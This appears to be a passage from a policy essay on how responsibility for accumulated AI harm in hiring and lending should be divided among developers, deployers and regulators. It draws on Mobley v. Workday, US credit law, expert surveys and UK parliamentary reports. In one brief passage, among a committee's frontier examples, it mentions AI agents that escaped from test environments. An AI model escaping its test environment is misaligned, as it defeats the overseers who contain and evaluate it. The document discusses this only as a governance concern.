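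But a court can divide the blame only after someone notices the harm and sues. Under the 2024 law, a public official would have received some warnings and could have compared them. The 2026 law relies more on individual applicants, who receive better explanations of their own cases but learn nothing about anyone else's.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether job applicants can hold a software vendor responsible under much older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

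Workday argued that federal job discrimination laws didn't cover it because it sells software and its customers do the hiring. But those laws apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to the software the traditional hiring task of choosing which applicants to reject and which to advance. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent merely because an employer used one to sort applicants. Lin dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

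In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or older. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections over the period in question. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants assessed by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that only employees, not job applicants, can use the age-discrimination law to challenge an apparently neutral practice with unequal effects.

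These rulings concern only whether the case may go ahead, not whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. Still, the agent theory matters for harm that accumulates across firms, because it let Mobley sue the company whose software all the employers used and ask a court to look at their rejections together. He would have struggled to show a pattern by suing one employer over one rejection.

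The theory fits vendors better than frontier developers. A vendor that recommends rejecting an applicant does part of the employer's job, but a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may never have agreed to screen applicants and may not know that a customer uses it to do so. Under Lin's reasoning, such a developer looks more like the seller of the spreadsheet, at least until it offers its own hiring product.

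Government agencies may also not enforce the existing law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the agent theory in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that allege unequal effects rather than deliberate discrimination. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue, but they depend on someone having the time and money to bring them.

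### Explaining a refusal of credit

American credit law gives the lender a more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

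These rules make no exception for complicated models. A lender would probably break them if it used the Mistral model tested by Agarwal and colleagues and passed on "Other" as the reason for half of its refusals. A lender that must give specific reasons has to buy a product that can supply them, so a duty on deployers alone can change what vendors and developers build. This supports the objection to developer thresholds.

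However, an explanation doesn't reveal unequal treatment. Suppose a model counts a short credit history against applicants from one neighbourhood more heavily than against everyone else. An applicant from that neighbourhood may get a truthful letter giving "short credit history" as the reason. The letter helps the applicant prepare for the next application, but it can't show that somebody elsewhere with the same history got a loan.

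Federal rules on unequal effects have also weakened. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing claims based on unequal effects from Regulation B, and it adopted the change in April 2026. Deliberate discrimination in lending is still illegal, and home loan applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers unequal effects. But a biased model usually harms people without anyone intending it, so the claim that deployers "already answer" for such harm is less true of ordinary American lending than it was in 2024.

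### Experts on who should set the limit

All of these laws regulate how companies behave, but none sets a limit on harm from lawful, careful use. Someone has to set that limit before anyone can call an accumulated harm intolerable.

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify whether a company had crossed a threshold and governments should be able to enforce thresholds. Many saw a conflict of interest when companies judge their own risks, because a company that wants to stay below the limit may understate a risk, deliberately or not.

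Their view that not every threshold should be model-based affects who can set thresholds. If a threshold depends on deployment context, such as how many lenders use a model and for what, a developer lacks much of the information needed to set or check it, so someone who can see the deployers' results has to take part.

A smaller survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024), reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, also found support for outside control. Among 76 specialists in fields that included weapons, critical infrastructure and discrimination, support for having third parties set the thresholds for intolerable risk ranged from 51 to 78 per cent.

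Both surveys have limits. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, but only 166 took part and 116 finished. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI experts, many of whom advise governments and may be more likely than others to favour shared decisions. Experts are well placed to estimate that a tool will wrongly reject 50,000 people, but they have no special authority to say whether a country should tolerate that.

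### Two committees in Westminster

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, makes this distinction. It argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by the country's research, innovation and academic institutions. The first of the ten gaps it finds in British policy is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include no independent checks on companies' safety claims, weak arrangements for compensation, and no power to restrict or stop deployment.

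Two months earlier, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions the committee might put to the companies, including whether they should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing. The committee's November report explains the danger of relying on goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will get access before release, or that any action will follow when it and a company disagree about safety.

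The committee's introduction is mainly about frontier AI, with examples such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents that escaped from test environments. But it also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights with remedies. Those proposals could cover a wrongly refused loan if the government defines harm broadly enough.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, had already made the broader case in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. It found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee's examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software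 that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the committee's 20 recommendations would give both developers and deployers a duty of due diligence.

The committee holds that responsibility should belong to whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This is sensible, but that party isn't always the developer. In the example of the bank that raised its cut-off, the bank could have prevented the harm most easily, but if every vendor's product inherits the same bias against a dialect, the developer is best able to prevent it. The principle therefore supports dividing duties by the cause of the harm, and is a reason to oppose contracts that pass all the liability to one side.

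British law so far does little of this. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government has not introduced the law on the most powerful models that Labour promised in 2024. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a power to make rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they hadn't used it by mid-October.

### Where the safety institutes look

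Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests advanced models. In 2025 both governments shifted the focus of these bodies towards security, which may make them less suited to monitoring accumulated harm.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February and announced that it would not focus on bias. This was a change from 2023, when Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, told MPs that officials saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. The narrower remit still had critics in December 2025, when an MP argued that the government must give safety and security equal importance, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

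The US Commerce Department made a similar change in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Discrimination in hiring and lending was not among the centre's priorities.

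A specialised institute makes sense because a team that knows how to test whether a model can design a pathogen doesn't necessarily know how to audit a bank, and a government can assign bank audits to another regulator. The weakness in Britain is that nobody has an overview of all AI harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with particular harms but no single body coordinates them.

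The most urgent British debate is also still about capabilities. On 30 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI-enabled attacks and systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Byrne (2026) records in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham answered by quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies are using AI to build their next models. It is reasonable for the institute to raise this danger, but a body with that task is unlikely to spend much time tracking impacts such as refused loans.

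### One list of intolerable risks

A government could begin with one list of intolerable risks that binds everyone. Participants in the closed session at the 2025 Athens Roundtable tried something like this. According to The Future Society, they identified seven areas for red lines, including human rights and justice as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The specific proposals received notable support but not full agreement.

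A common list makes it harder for a company to treat discrimination as less serious simply because another department handles it, but the same words may require quite different things of different companies. Lawmakers can deal with this by giving providers and deployers different duties under the same prohibition, as the EU's newest ban does. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Cooley explains that a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so providers have to anticipate misuse by others.

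This works well for an image that should never exist, but less well for refusals of credit, because most refusals are legitimate and it is rarely clear from a single refusal whether it is. A list of intolerable harms could include large-scale unfair refusal, but every lender could believe in good faith that it wasn't contributing.

### Separate limits for developers and deployers

Regulators could instead set one limit for developers and another for deployers. A developer might have to keep its model's scores for matched applications less than one point apart, while a lender might have to keep its wrongful refusals below 150 a year. Each would control most of what it was responsible for, and an inspector could check each limit separately. Separate limits address the objection about responsibility better than a common list does.

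Limits on individual companies can still allow too much harm in total. Suppose the government decides that the country should tolerate no more than 20,000 wrongful loan refusals a year. If 400 lenders each wrongly refuse 100 people, the total is 40,000, twice the national limit, even if every lender and the developer comply with their own limits. The regulator could halve the total by lowering each lender's limit to 50, but it would return to 40,000 if another 400 lenders adopted the model and each reached that limit.

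A limit that tightens automatically as more lenders join would prevent this, but it would also penalize existing users for their competitors' decisions. A small lender could become non-compliant without changing its practices, because a large bank had bought the same product.

### A public body that monitors the total

In the remaining arrangement, a public body collects results from deployers, adds them up, and decides who must act when the total approaches the limit. In this example, it would see all 40,000 refusals. If they shared one cause in the model, the body could order the developer to correct it. If most came from 30 lenders with unusually strict cut-offs, it could leave the developer and the other 370 lenders alone.

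Participants at the Athens Roundtable argued for something similar when discussing manipulation and harm to children. They thought tests before release were not enough because these harms build up through repeated use, so they recommended compulsory monitoring of widely used systems, incident reporting, and regular checks by outsiders. The Future Society adds that incident records can help governments revise their red lines. Some participants also warned that systemic harms may never be addressed if industry insists on quantified evidence before anyone acts. Collecting the figures centrally would partly address that concern, because victims wouldn't have to produce the evidence.

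The EU has the beginnings of such a body in its AI Office, but the Omnibus awkwardly split supervision between the office and national authorities. Cooley reports that the office alone will supervise an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. National authorities remain in charge in certain areas, including financial institutions. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise an identical tool that a start-up built on the same model. If a flaw affected 1,000 products from different vendors, many authorities could each end up investigating part of the problem, and somebody would still have to combine their findings.

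Monitoring also requires sensitive data. Nobody can compare refusal rates between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity, and about 60 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics data didn't state theirs. European lawmakers kept a rule that lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary. This protects privacy but may leave a regulator with too little information about small groups.

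A monitor couldn't replace capability thresholds for sudden catastrophes such as a biological attack. It would also need a limit to enforce, and if it chose that limit itself, officials would be making the decision that the business committee wants to leave to a government answerable to Parliament. A legislature could set the maximum and let the monitor decide how to share out the reductions, much as governments set limits on air pollution and leave regulators to deal with individual factories.

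American mortgage lending shows that central records are feasible. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most lenders report each application to the government, including the outcome, the reasons for any refusal, and the applicant's race where known. Since 2018 they have also had to name any automated underwriting system they used. They don't have to report which AI model is inside that system, so a regulator couldn't yet trace a pattern of refusals to one frontier developer. Adding one question to the form would make that possible. American hiring has no equivalent record of rejected applicants.
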